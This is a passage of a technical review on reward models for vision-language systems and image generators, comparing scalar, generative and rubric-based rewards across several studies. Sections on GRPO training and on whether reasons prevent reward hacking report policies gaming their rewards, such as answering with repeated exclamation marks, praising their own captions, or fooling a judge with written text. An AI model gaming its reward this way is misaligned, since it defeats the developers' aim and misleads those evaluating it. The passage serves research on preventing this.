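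| Training set | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward's pairs | 200,000 | 75.6 | 89.4 | 61.7 |
| MMPR | 2 million | 78.7 | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 65.3 |
| Olmo-2 (text) | 378,000 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 71.4 |
| Tulu-3 (text) | 65,000 | 55.1 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Ultra-Hard (text) | 63,000 | 56.1 | 82.3 | 68.4 |
| Mixed sources (text) | 63,000 | 65.6 | 84.7 | 71.4 |

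Text pairs alone are enough to train a competitive reward model for answers about images. On Multimodal RewardBench, models trained on three of the four text sets outscored every model trained on a multimodal set. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the only multimodal set that produced a better model than the text sets was R1-Reward's, which includes MM-RLHF's own data. The text-trained models did much worse than the models trained with images on VL-RewardBench, especially on hallucination, where they scored 58% to 63%, compared with 78% to 96%.

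The team credits the large amount of safety and mathematics material in the text data. The model also retains the ability to interpret images from its pretraining, so it may apply standards learned from text pairs to images. But a text-trained model could also do well because many benchmark pairs can be solved without the image. Testing these models with the images removed would help separate the two explanations, but the team reports no such test.

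Training on more pairs did not always produce a better reward model. Ultra-Hard contains about a fifth of UltraFeedback's pairs, those with the largest differences in rating, and a model trained on it did nearly as well as one trained on 300,000 pairs from the same source. A model trained on SHP's 348,000 text pairs scored 35.9% on VL-RewardBench, well below chance.

Text pairs improved multimodal judgements, but adding multimodal pairs to the text pairs did not improve judgements of pure text. Language models without vision also judged pure text better than multimodal models did. BaseReward therefore recommends separate reward models for prompts with and without images.

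### Training a policy with each reward

The team then used BaseReward to train a policy, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with GRPO. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt and went through the prompts once. The prompts covered perception, charts and reasoning, and all had known answers, so the team could compare four rewards:

- **Rule:** 1 if the answer exactly matches the known one, and 0 otherwise.
- **BaseReward:** the scalar model's score.
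- **Hybrid:** 1 for an exact match, and otherwise BaseReward's score, which a sigmoid function converts to a value between 0 and 1.
- **R1-Reward:** the sum of an answer's preference scores from comparisons with each of the other seven, in both orders.

These are the policy's scores before and after training:

| Test | Before | Rule | R1-Reward | BaseReward | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 43.1 | 46.3 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 47.5 |
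| MMBench, general | 77.7 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| MMStar, general | 54.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 45.2 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, reasoning | 36.9 | 36.4 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| V*, visual detail | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| MathVista, mathematics | 61.8 | 63.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-Wild, conversation | 82.3 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
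| WildVision, conversation | 48.4 | 46.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Average gain | | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The paper describes BaseReward as better than R1-Reward on every benchmark, but in its own results BaseReward is slightly behind on MMBench and MathVista. The average gain is twice as large with BaseReward as with R1-Reward, though the difference is only 0.8 points and the team reports no repeated runs. Data is again a confounder, because the team did not train a policy with the scalar model trained on R1-Reward's 200,000 pairs.

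Even so, the experiment is a useful check on the benchmarks. R1-Reward has a published score 9 points higher than BaseReward's on Multimodal RewardBench, but it was no better for training this policy. *RRC* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in text models. It compares a scalar and a generative reward model trained on the same pairs, starting from the same small Llama model. The generative model ranked answers much better, but using the probability of its verdict as a reward brought only marginal improvements in reinforcement learning.

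The hybrid reward did best on eight of the nine tests. The rule alone improved mathematics but made the policy worse at conversation, while both reward models did the opposite. In the hybrid, BaseReward's score can never raise a wrong answer above a right one. That score matters most when all eight answers are wrong. The rule alone gives each of them 0, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, but the hybrid still ranks them. If all eight are right, the hybrid gives them all 1, so it does not reward a clearer explanation.

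### The cost of written judgements

A judge that compares two answers at a time becomes expensive when it has to rank a group. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size:

| Judge | Work for N answers | 4 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | N scoring passes | 4 | 8 |
| Critique-based | N critiques and N scoring passes | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 |
| Generative, one order | N(N−1)/2 verdicts | 6 | 28 |
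| Generative, both orders | N(N−1) verdicts | 12 | 56 |

In the GRPO experiment, R1-Reward therefore had to generate 56 comparisons per prompt, while BaseReward needed eight scoring passes. The paper gives no timings but reports that waiting for R1-Reward took up a substantial part of training. R1-Reward takes a lot of compute to use, although training it took only about 20 hours on four GPUs.

Showing R1-Reward all the answers at once would take less computation than comparing them in pairs, but it makes the model less accurate. When Yang and colleagues had it choose the best of four answers directly, its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 40.0% on images and from 44.9% to 36.0% on videos. Random guessing would get 25% on either. Most general models changed by less than 5 points, so R1-Reward's training on pairs may have made it less flexible.

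### Comparing answers without writing

Yang and colleagues' own scalar model, from April 2026, compares answers without generating any text, because it reads all the candidates in a single pass. A two-layer head turns the network's internal state at the last token of each answer into a score. The loss for a group is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}},$$

where $r_{\text{best}}$ is the score of the answer that annotators ranked first. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. If four captions score 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3 and the first is the best, its predicted probability of being best is 39% and the loss is 0.95.

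The network processes the answers from left to right, so each answer's score can depend only on that answer and the ones before it. Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training to discourage a preference for any position. The same answer can still get different scores in different groups, so scores are comparable only within a group.

To test the design, the team trained models on 73,000 samples, some to score answers together and others to score them one at a time. Joint scoring raised the average over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% with Molmo2-4B, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% with Qwen3-VL-4B. With Qwen3-VL-4B, scoring one at a time was better on all three benchmarks of image pairs, including VL-RewardBench (67.4% against 63.6%). Joint scoring was better on videos and at choosing the best of four answers about images (58.8% against 49.6%).

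The nearly fourfold speedup with four answers applies to videos, where joint scoring's time per video stayed almost constant as the number of answers rose from 2 to 16. On images, joint scoring was only about twice as fast. Yang and colleagues estimate that their model needs 2 to 17 times less computation than earlier open reward models on images, though part of this comes from its smaller network. On videos, they describe its computational requirements only as competitive.

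They then trained Molmo2-4B as a policy with GRPO on 50,000 open-ended prompts, with four answers per prompt:

| Reward | WildVision | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Joint scoring | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |
| One answer at a time | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |

Joint scoring also preserved the policy's performance on 24 standard tests. The last row shows the best of four runs with the conventional scalar model. Two of the other three runs ended in reward hacking. In one, the policy answered every prompt with repeated exclamation marks, and in the other, its hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%.

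Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the direct comparison between answers, but the runs also differed in other ways. None of the four conventional runs matched the joint run in both learning rate and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and three of them, including the two that failed, had a weaker penalty. The conventional reward model was probably also less accurate, judging by the 73,000-sample test. BaseReward also scores each answer separately, and the policy trained with it improved on eight of nine tests, so separate scoring doesn't by itself make GRPO unstable.

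## Explained scores for image generation: RationalRewards

An image generator can also be a policy. It takes a written request, sometimes with a picture to edit, and produces a picture for the reward model to score. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter multimodal language model to write its reasons before its scores. Generators trained with those scores improved more than generators trained with the study's scalar rewards, but it's unclear how much of that improvement came from the reasons.

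The model gives each picture a decimal score from 1 to 4 on each of up to four aspects. Text faithfulness measures how well the picture matches the request, and physical and visual quality covers lighting, anatomy and artefacts. Text rendering applies only when the request calls for writing in the picture. Image faithfulness applies only to edits and measures how much of the original picture is preserved.

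### Recovering reasons from bare labels

Wang and colleagues had a larger model supply the reasons that preference labels leave out:

1. The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, sees the request, both pictures and a hint stating which one people preferred. It explains that preference aspect by aspect, with scores.
2. The teacher then reads the explanation without the hint and says which picture it favours. The team drops explanations that don't lead back to the label. About 72% survive.
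3. The student, Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to write the surviving explanations from the request and pictures alone.

The hint matters because even strong models often choose differently from annotators. Gemini 3 Pro picks the picture annotators rejected in about a quarter of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, and a teacher without the hint would write explanations favoring the rejected picture even more often.

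The method has a justification in probability theory. Let $x$ be the request with its two pictures, $y$ the label and $z$ an explanation. The student's probability for the label is a sum over every explanation it might write, which is far too many to compute. Wang and colleagues instead raise a quantity that can never exceed the logarithm of that probability, called the evidence lower bound:

$$\log P_\theta(y\mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,P_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

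Here $q$ is the distribution of explanations that the teacher writes in step 1, when it knows the label. The first term on the right is high when the explanation makes the label easy to predict, and step 2 raises it by discarding explanations that fail to do so. The second term, a KL divergence, measures how far the student's unaided explanations are from the teacher's. Step 3 reduces this divergence, which amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text because $q$ is fixed by then.

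Suppose a request asks for a dog on a grey sofa, and the student is equally likely to write either of two explanations for why picture B beat picture A. The label has a probability of 90% given "The sofa in A is brown" and 50% given "A looks dull", so its overall probability is 70%, whose logarithm is −0.36. If the teacher always mentions the brown sofa, the bound is $\ln 0.9 - \ln 2 = -0.80$. If fine-tuning makes the student mention the sofa 90% of the time, the bound rises to −0.21 and the label's probability rises to 86%.

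The bound favours explanations that predict the label, whether or not they are true. The formula for step 2 gives the teacher the pictures again, but the published prompt contains only the request and the explanation. The explanation already names a winner for each aspect, so this step mostly tests whether the text matches the label. An explanation that describes a nonexistent flaw in the losing picture still passes. Wang and colleagues say the filter rejects hallucinations, but it can reject only those that favour the wrong picture. As with any generated critique, the reasons add no evidence about what annotators thought beyond the label.

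### From pairs to single pictures

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each picture, but a model trained only to compare pictures often does badly when given just one. The teacher therefore scored every picture separately, using the surviving comparison as a hint that it was told not to mention. The student was trained on about 57,600 comparisons and 98,000 single-picture assessments.

The evidence lower bound doesn't cover this step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both pictures in a pair might get high scores even though one is clearly worse, and that a picture's score might depend on which picture it was compared with. They described each score level to keep the scale consistent. They describe no check that the preferred picture gets the higher average.

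### Agreement with annotators

The main scalar rival for edits is the model from *EditReward* (2025), trained on more than 200,000 manually annotated pairs. These are the preference accuracies, in percent, on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and on GenAI-Bench, another set of human comparisons:

| Judge | RewardBench 2, text-to-image | RewardBench 2, editing | GenAI-Bench, text-to-image | GenAI-Bench, editing |
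|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 59.4 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, plain distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards, 8B | 64.2 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, the teacher | 64.1 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| EditReward, 7B | – | 67.2 | – | 65.7 |
| RationalRewards, 7B | 62.3 | 68.5 | 66.4 | 75.7 |

Plain distillation trains the same student on the same amount of the teacher's output, without the hint or the filter. On text-to-image pairs it scored 57.4%, below the untrained student, while RationalRewards scored 64.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they produced the explanations. But the hint also brings human preferences into the training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the labels. The labels clearly helped, since the student outperformed its teacher on edits.

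The two 7B models give the fairest comparison with a scalar model, though their training data differ. RationalRewards leads by 10 points on GenAI-Bench but by only 1.3 on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a gap within the noise for 1,000 pairs.

Wang and colleagues also report that RationalRewards needed 10 to 20 times less data than comparable models. It used 80,000 pairs, of which 30,000 were for editing. The total is about a twelfth of what UnifiedReward used, but EditReward used less than seven times as much data as RationalRewards, even counting only the editing pairs. They note that part of the saving comes from the teacher model's existing knowledge.

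### Training image generators

The team trained the generators with the method from *DiffusionNFT* (2025). For each request, the generator makes a group of pictures, and the reward model gives each one a raw score $r$. The method turns that score into a weight between 0 and 1,

$$w = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average and $Z$ sets the scale. It then adds noise to the finished pictures and adjusts the generator's noise removal so that it moves towards pictures with high weights and away from those with low ones.

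Each picture therefore needs a single number, which Wang and colleagues get by averaging the scores for the aspects that apply. A nearly perfect poster with an unreadable title might score 4, 4 and 1, and a mediocre poster 3, 3 and 3, so both would get 3.0. The paper describes the reward as "dense, per-dimension", but the generator doesn't receive the separate scores or the reasons for them.

The scalar rival, MultiReward, is the combination of signals that *DiffusionNFT* used. A second rival was the teacher itself, Qwen3-VL-32B, which judged the pictures without any preference training. The test was *UniGenBench++* (2025), with 600 prompts and ten categories, which Gemini 2.5 Pro grades:

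| Reward | FLUX.1-dev | SD-3.5-Medium | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.97 (61.0) | 60.71 (60.7) | 78.36 (78.4) |
| MultiReward | 60.12 (60.1) | 62.55 (59.6) | 75.61 (75.6) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.53 (64.6) | 66.71 (62.7) | 80.17 (79.6) |
| RationalRewards | 70.34 (67.9) | 70.56 (65.8) | 82.60 (81.1) |

The first number in each cell is the published overall score, and the number in brackets is the mean of the ten published category scores. The two agree before training, but most of the overall scores after training are too high. FLUX.1-dev's gain with RationalRewards is 9.4 points as published and 7.0 by the category means. With MultiReward, SD-3.5-Medium's published gain of 1.8 points becomes a loss of 1.1 by the category means. RationalRewards ranks first by either measure. The paper's text also gives 62.55 and 66.71 as FLUX.1-dev's results with the two rivals, but those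 figures belong to SD-3.5-Medium.

Scores fell in some categories. RationalRewards raised FLUX.1-dev's score for writing in pictures from 32.2 to 52.6 but lowered SD-3.5-Medium's from 15.2 to 10.1. MultiReward, which includes a text-reading program, raised SD-3.5-Medium's score to 21.8. Averaging may have caused the drop, because improvements in other aspects can offset worse lettering. Also, if all the pictures in a group have illegible writing, their scores for that aspect give little guidance on which picture to imitate. MultiReward lowered all three generators' style scores by 9 to 12 points.

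The 32B judge ranks the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 as accurately as RationalRewards does, yet it improved the category means by only about half as much or less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an untrained judge's inconsistent scoring of single pictures, which a test on pairs doesn't measure. *Read It Back*, which used nine multimodal models with 4 to 235 billion parameters as rewards for image generators, also found that larger models were not always better. The choice of training requests may also have favoured RationalRewards, because Wang's team picked requests whose first pictures RationalRewards itself had scored below 3.0.

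### Critique and retry without training

RationalRewards can also use its written critique to revise the request. After the generator makes a picture, RationalRewards scores it, explains the faults and rewrites the request. If any aspect scores below 3.0, the generator tries once more with the new request. If the picture shows a dog on a brown sofa, the critique might point out that the colour is wrong and the new request might specify light grey upholstery, details that a score of 2.4 could not convey.

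Wang and colleagues compared this loop with reinforcement learning on two image editors, using ImgEdit-Bench and GEdit-Bench:

| Method | FLUX.1 Kontext, ImgEdit | FLUX.1 Kontext, GEdit | Qwen-Image-Edit, ImgEdit | Qwen-Image-Edit, GEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged editor | 3.52 | 6.51 | 4.27 | 7.56 |
| Training with EditReward | 3.66 | 6.88 | 4.25 | 7.77 |
| Training with Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.67 | 6.82 | 4.25 | 7.79 |
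| Training with RationalRewards | 3.84 | 7.37 | 4.38 | 8.29 |
| Critique and retry | 4.01 | 7.23 | 4.43 | 8.33 |

The loop beat training in three of the four columns. Results on FLUX.1 Kontext depended on the type of edit. Scores for extracting objects rose from 2.15 to 3.37 with the loop and to 2.68 with training. Scores for removing objects rose from 2.94 to 3.84 with the loop, while training left them nearly unchanged at 2.92. Scores for combining several edits fell from 2.96 to 2.70 with the loop and rose to 3.09 with training.

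The paper is inconsistent about which editor the loop used. According to the abstract, the loop needs no changes to the generator, but the discussion of results describes it as an addition to the trained editors. If it was added to the trained editors, the last row doesn't compare the two methods. The visual quality scores on GEdit-Bench suggest that the loop used the unchanged editor. FLUX.1 Kontext scored 7.37 unchanged, 8.24 after training and 7.61 with the loop, so adding the loop to the trained editor would have undone much of the improvement from training.

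Looking at the picture seems to help. On PICA-Bench, which tests whether edits obey physics, rewriting the request in advance raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 41.1 to 45.3, and the loop raised it to 48.1. The corresponding scores for Qwen-Image-Edit were 49.7, 51.0 and 55.7. But the loop also gives the editor a second attempt at every picture it rejects. A fairer test would let the editor make two pictures from the original request and keep the better one. Another useful test would run the loop with an untrained judge.

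The compute comparison is also unclear. The paper reports that the critique takes 0.4 seconds per picture, which excludes the time to generate the second picture. It lists training as taking 384 GPU-hours in one place and about 16 in another. Whichever figure is right, a developer only has to train the model once but has to run the loop for every picture.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the editors could already make better pictures if given better requests. They acknowledge that the longer requests might simply contain more information, which would help any editor.

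### Whether reasons prevent reward hacking

When the team trained Qwen-Image with MultiReward, the reward kept rising while the pictures visibly deteriorated. With RationalRewards, the reward and the benchmark scores rose together. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model that has to justify every score can't easily give a high one without evidence in the picture.

That argument assumes that the reward model describes the picture correctly. A generator trained on the scores may produce pictures that mislead the judge, making both the reasons and the score wrong. In *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), for example, a search for pictures that a multimodal judge would accept as an analogue clock showing 4:45 found one with "4:45" written on the face. That judge only had to answer yes or no. Asking for reasons might have exposed the mistake, or the judge might have cited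 the writing as proof.

Scalar rewards are open to this kind of exploitation. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a 27-billion-parameter scalar model on about 5 million human votes. When they optimised a generator against it alone, the reward kept rising after image quality had levelled off and begun to fall. They got better results by keeping the scalar score and adding checklists and detectors for known exploits.

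However, the comparison in *RationalRewards* changes much more than whether the reward includes reasons. MultiReward combines an object detector, a text reader and three older scoring models, PickScore, ClipScore and HPSv2.1, so it is a weak stand-in for a modern scalar model trained on the same labels. MultiReward also worked better in *DiffusionNFT*, the paper that developed it. There, training on these five signals in stages raised SD-3.5-Medium's score on ImageReward, a preference model left out of the training, from 0.85 to 1.49.

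Wang and colleagues' training curves suggest another explanation. They report that MultiReward barely distinguished between a strong generator's pictures, and that EditReward's scores varied so much that training became unstable. A scalar model could avoid both problems if its scores had a suitable spread. The training method also matters. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reduced reward hacking in DiffusionNFT and kept rewards high by adding an adaptive penalty for moving away from the starting generator.

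*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, 2026) found that training on preferences weakened reward models' ability to count objects and match them with their attributes. Adding training pairs with the same picture but different prompts produced a reward model that improved generators by an average of 5.5% on difficult compositions.

RationalRewards lacks a control in which a scalar model built on Qwen3-VL-8B is trained on the same 80,000 labels, then used to train the same generators on the same requests. A second control model could predict the four aspect scores without writing reasons. If it did as well as RationalRewards, the benefit would come from judging several aspects or from the teacher's knowledge, and the written reasons would be unnecessary during training.

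### Z-Reward: reasoning distilled into a score

In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a model that gives scores without reasons, although it learned to score from a model that reasons. The signal the image generator receives still comes from numerical scores, even though the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "beyond scalar rewards".

The human data are richer than those behind RationalRewards. Annotators rated each picture on realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and alignment with the request, using a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. They could consult 15 to 20 examples of each score level, and compared pictures made from the same request to adjust close scores by half a point.

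The teacher, a 27-billion-parameter model, reasons about the picture and then assigns a probability to each possible score. Its final score is the average weighted by those probabilities,

$$\mu = \sum_s s\,q(s).$$

This preserves small differences between pictures, since averages of 3.8 and 4.2 might both become a written score of 4. The team trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer $\mu$ came to the annotators' score. They also added losses that act directly on the probabilities. One of these trains the gap between two pictures' scores to match the annotated gap, whereas Bradley–Terry training always favours a wider gap.

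The student has 9 billion parameters and learns to give the teacher's probabilities $q_T$ straight from the request and picture, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_T(s\mid \text{picture},\text{reasoning})\,\|\,q_{\text{student}}(s\mid \text{picture})\big).$$

These are the preference accuracies on the team's own test set:

| Model | Writes reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 27B, fine-tuned on scores | No | 81.4% |
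| 27B teacher | Yes | 89.6% |
| 9B, fine-tuned on scores | No | 74.6% |
| 9B, trained like the teacher | Yes | 84.0% |
| 9B, taught the teacher's reasoning | Yes | 83.1% |
| 9B student, taught the teacher's scores | No | 88.6% |

The student is more accurate than the two 9B models that reason, and it produces one token per judgement while they produce about 750. A good judge therefore doesn't always have to write out its reasons when it is used. It is less clear whether reasoning was necessary in training. The student learned from a model three times its size, and the team didn't distil a 27B judge that scores without reasoning for comparison. Jin and colleagues also report that the teacher's score sometimes depends only weakly on its reasoning, which they attribute to the losses applied directly to the scores.

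A written explanation also interrupts the calculation of gradients, because it is a series of separate word choices. The student writes no explanation, so the team could use it to calculate how a small change to any part of the picture would alter the score, and pass that information back to the generator. This feedback is much more detailed than one number per picture.

After the team trained the generator with these gradients, annotators compared its pictures with those of the original generator on 400 new requests. They preferred the new picture more often than the old one, by a margin of 41.3 percentage points. The team didn't train the generator with any other reward, so the result shows that the student's scores are useful but not that they are better than those of an ordinary scalar model trained on the same ratings.

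## Scoring by explicit criteria

RationalRewards and Z-Reward judge every picture on the same few aspects, such as how well it matches the request. A rubric is usually a longer, more specific list of criteria, sometimes written for a single prompt. A judge checks the answer against the criteria, and a formula usually turns the results into a reward. Developers can see why an answer got its reward, but the policy usually receives only the reward.

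### From criteria to a reward

The criteria can come from people, from a strong model that writes a new list for each prompt, from a model that studies past preference labels, or from the user. The judge is normally a language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If $s_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the usual reward is

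$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here are four criteria for a caption of the dog asleep on a grey sofa, applied to two captions:

| Criterion | Weight | "A dog and a cat are on a grey sofa" | "An animal is asleep on a sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the dog | 0.4 | Yes | No |
| Mentions nothing absent from the photograph | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Says that the animal is asleep | 0.2 | No | Yes |
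| Gives the sofa's colour | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first caption invents a cat and the second is vague. They get different results on the individual criteria, but their weighted sums are equal, so GRPO would give both the same advantage. Four yes/no criteria have 16 possible outcomes, which these weights reduce to 11 scores. Weights in the ratio 8:4:2:1 would give every outcome its own score, but the policy would still get only one number, and identifying the dog would outweigh the other three criteria combined.

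Some methods combine the criteria into a weighted sum despite this loss. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) used such a sum to train captioning models with GRPO. Five models described each image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a detail as correct if at least three of them mentioned it. It then wrote a criterion for each such detail that the policy's caption had missed or got wrong, and weighted it 1, 2 or 3 by severity. GPT-4.1 compared the trained 7-billion-parameter policy's captions with those of the untrained model. The trained policy's win rate was 20.8 percentage points above 50% with one training set and 14.4 points above with another.

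As a baseline, Huang and colleagues had a prompted model compare each caption with a reference and give the caption a single score from 0 to 10. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained on these scores learned to praise its own caption instead of describing the image, and won only 7.8% of comparisons with the untrained model. The baseline used a different judge that had not been trained on preferences, so the result is weak evidence about trained scalar reward models.

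### VisionReward: a weighted sum with learned weights

An earlier system, *VisionReward* (2024), learned its weights from preferences. Xu, Huang and colleagues wrote 61 yes/no questions about images and 64 about videos, and trained a model to answer them using 5 million answers from annotators. They then fitted one weight per question to people's choices between pairs of images or videos, using logistic regression on the differences between the answers for the two items. This regression minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, so VisionReward is a scalar reward model whose inputs are readable answers.

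To limit hidden trade-offs, Xu and colleagues grouped the questions into dimensions, such as quality and how well the sample matches the request. They used a pair for DPO only if the preferred sample scored at least as high as the other on every dimension. If each caption criterion were its own dimension, this rule would discard the pair above, because each caption scores higher than the other on at least one criterion.

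Training on about 5,000 pairs chosen by this stricter rule raised a video generator's score from 4.303 to 4.573, compared with 4.515 when the total score alone decided the pairs. Choosing by total score made the videos match their requests less well than before training, while the stricter rule improved the match. VisionReward both chose the pairs and graded the results, so these figures need an outside check. Each dimension's score is still a weighted sum, so strength on one criterion can still offset weakness on another within the same dimension.

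### Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards

In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave some criteria priority over the summed score. They collected prompts on which four open models disagreed and had several strong models draft rubrics for each prompt. They then merged the drafts, keeping the items that most of them contained. This produced 300,000 prompts with rubrics.

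Each criterion has a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3. Essential criteria cover what the question asks, and additional ones cover related facts. For example, if the question is how many aircraft are visible in a picture of three, the essential criterion is the number three, with a weight of 3. Three additional criteria, each with a weight of 1, cover the aircraft's models. A reply of "Three planes are visible" scores 3, and a reply that also identifies all three models scores 6.

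The policy wrote 32 answers to each prompt. A judge gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, repeated this three times, and kept the median. A pair could then enter DPO training only if it met these conditions:

1. The preferred answer gets full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one half credit.
2. The rejected answer fails an essential criterion or gets half credit on at least two.
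3. The weighted totals differ by at least 5.

From the pairs that qualified, the team took the four with the largest gaps for each prompt and used no answer more than twice.

The two replies about aircraft can't form a pair, because the short one meets the essential criterion and so can't be the rejected answer. If the first two caption criteria were essential, neither caption could be the preferred answer, because each fails one of them. Additional detail still affects training because it helps determine which pairs have the largest gaps.

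The rubrics made an untrained judge more accurate on some benchmarks. The table compares Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with and without them, and with a scalar model, Skywork-VL Reward:

| Benchmark | Judge alone | Judge, reasoning first | Judge with rubric | Skywork-VL Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 75.8 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 74.3 |
| VL-RewardBench | 65.5 | 60.2 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 70.7 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 59.9 |
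| VisionArena | 74.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 71.7 |
| WildVision | 72.5 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 65.1 |

The rubrics added 6 and 8 points on the first two benchmarks, which contain many factual errors, but no more than 1.4 on the others. A likely reason is that each rubric contains reference answers from stronger models, which the judge can check responses against. Yu and colleagues did not test the judge with reference answers alone, so it's unclear how much the criteria themselves contributed.

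Training on pairs chosen with rubrics raised the policy's average score on three tests of diagrams, charts and multi-step reasoning by only 1.6 points, from 81.1 to 82.7. Training on pairs chosen by outcome alone lowered the average to 75.8. This 5.3-point drop accounts for most of the 6.9-point difference between the two methods.

On the team's own broader benchmark, the policy's score rose from 59.5 to 61.0. The reported gain of 8.7 points compares the trained policy with the original model when it was told to be brief, which lowered its score to 52.4. Without the first two conditions, the trained policy scored 58.4, lower than before training. This supports checking the essential criteria before adding up the points.

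The policy itself never sees the criteria. DPO tells it only which of two answers was better, a limitation that Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Auto-Rubric as Reward

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) infers criteria from preference labels on as few as 100 image pairs. For each pair, a model writes five candidate rubrics that explain why one image was preferred. A separate model call checks whether judging the pair with each rubric reproduces the label. About 87% of rubrics pass on the first attempt, and fewer than 4% are discarded after up to five rounds of revision.

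The model then merges the surviving rubrics into one. The paper calls its rubrics "prompt-specific", but training uses the same merged rubric for every prompt in a task. The check used to filter the rubrics resembles the one in RationalRewards and has the same weakness, since a false explanation can pass if it favours the right image.

The judge avoids a weighted sum by reading the whole rubric, looking at both images and naming a winner. It can therefore treat an invented cat as worse than a vague description without giving either a fixed weight. However, the trade-off is then internal to the judge, and people can inspect it only through the reasons the judge writes.

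These are the preference accuracies on HPDv3, a large set of human comparisons, and on Multimodal RewardBench 2:

| Judge | HPDv3 | RewardBench 2, text-to-image | RewardBench 2, editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, scalar | 76.9 | 60.2 | – |
| EditReward, scalar | – | – | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with rubric | 70.2 | 62.7 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 | 75.1 | 77.4 |
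| Gemini 3.1 Pro with rubric | 78.3 | 78.9 | 79.2 |

The rubrics added 2 to 6 points to both judges' scores, but the smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, still trailed the scalar models on two of the three tests. Replacing it with Gemini 3.1 Pro added 9 to 18 points. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges have enough knowledge and lack only a structured way to apply it.

The rubric also barely reduced position bias. When the team swapped the two images, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on HPDv3 fell by 30.2 points without the rubric and 27.8 points with it. Adding example comparisons chosen by people cut the drop to 8.9 points and raised average accuracy to 90.8%. With a rubric and such examples, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 85.0%, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rubric alone. The examples came from each benchmark's training data, so they may also have taught the judge that benchmark's standards.

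The team then trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev. It made two images per prompt, and the winner received +1 and the loser −0.1. Running the same training with and without the rubric separates its effect from that of the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Test | Before training | Judge alone | Judge with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| DPG-Bench | 83.8 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| TIIF | 71.1 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
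| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |

The judge alone produced about 60% to 80% of each gain, and the rubric added a smaller but consistent improvement. The team didn't train the generator with a scalar reward model, so the experiment can't show which kind of reward works better.

### Omni-Reward: criteria stated by the user

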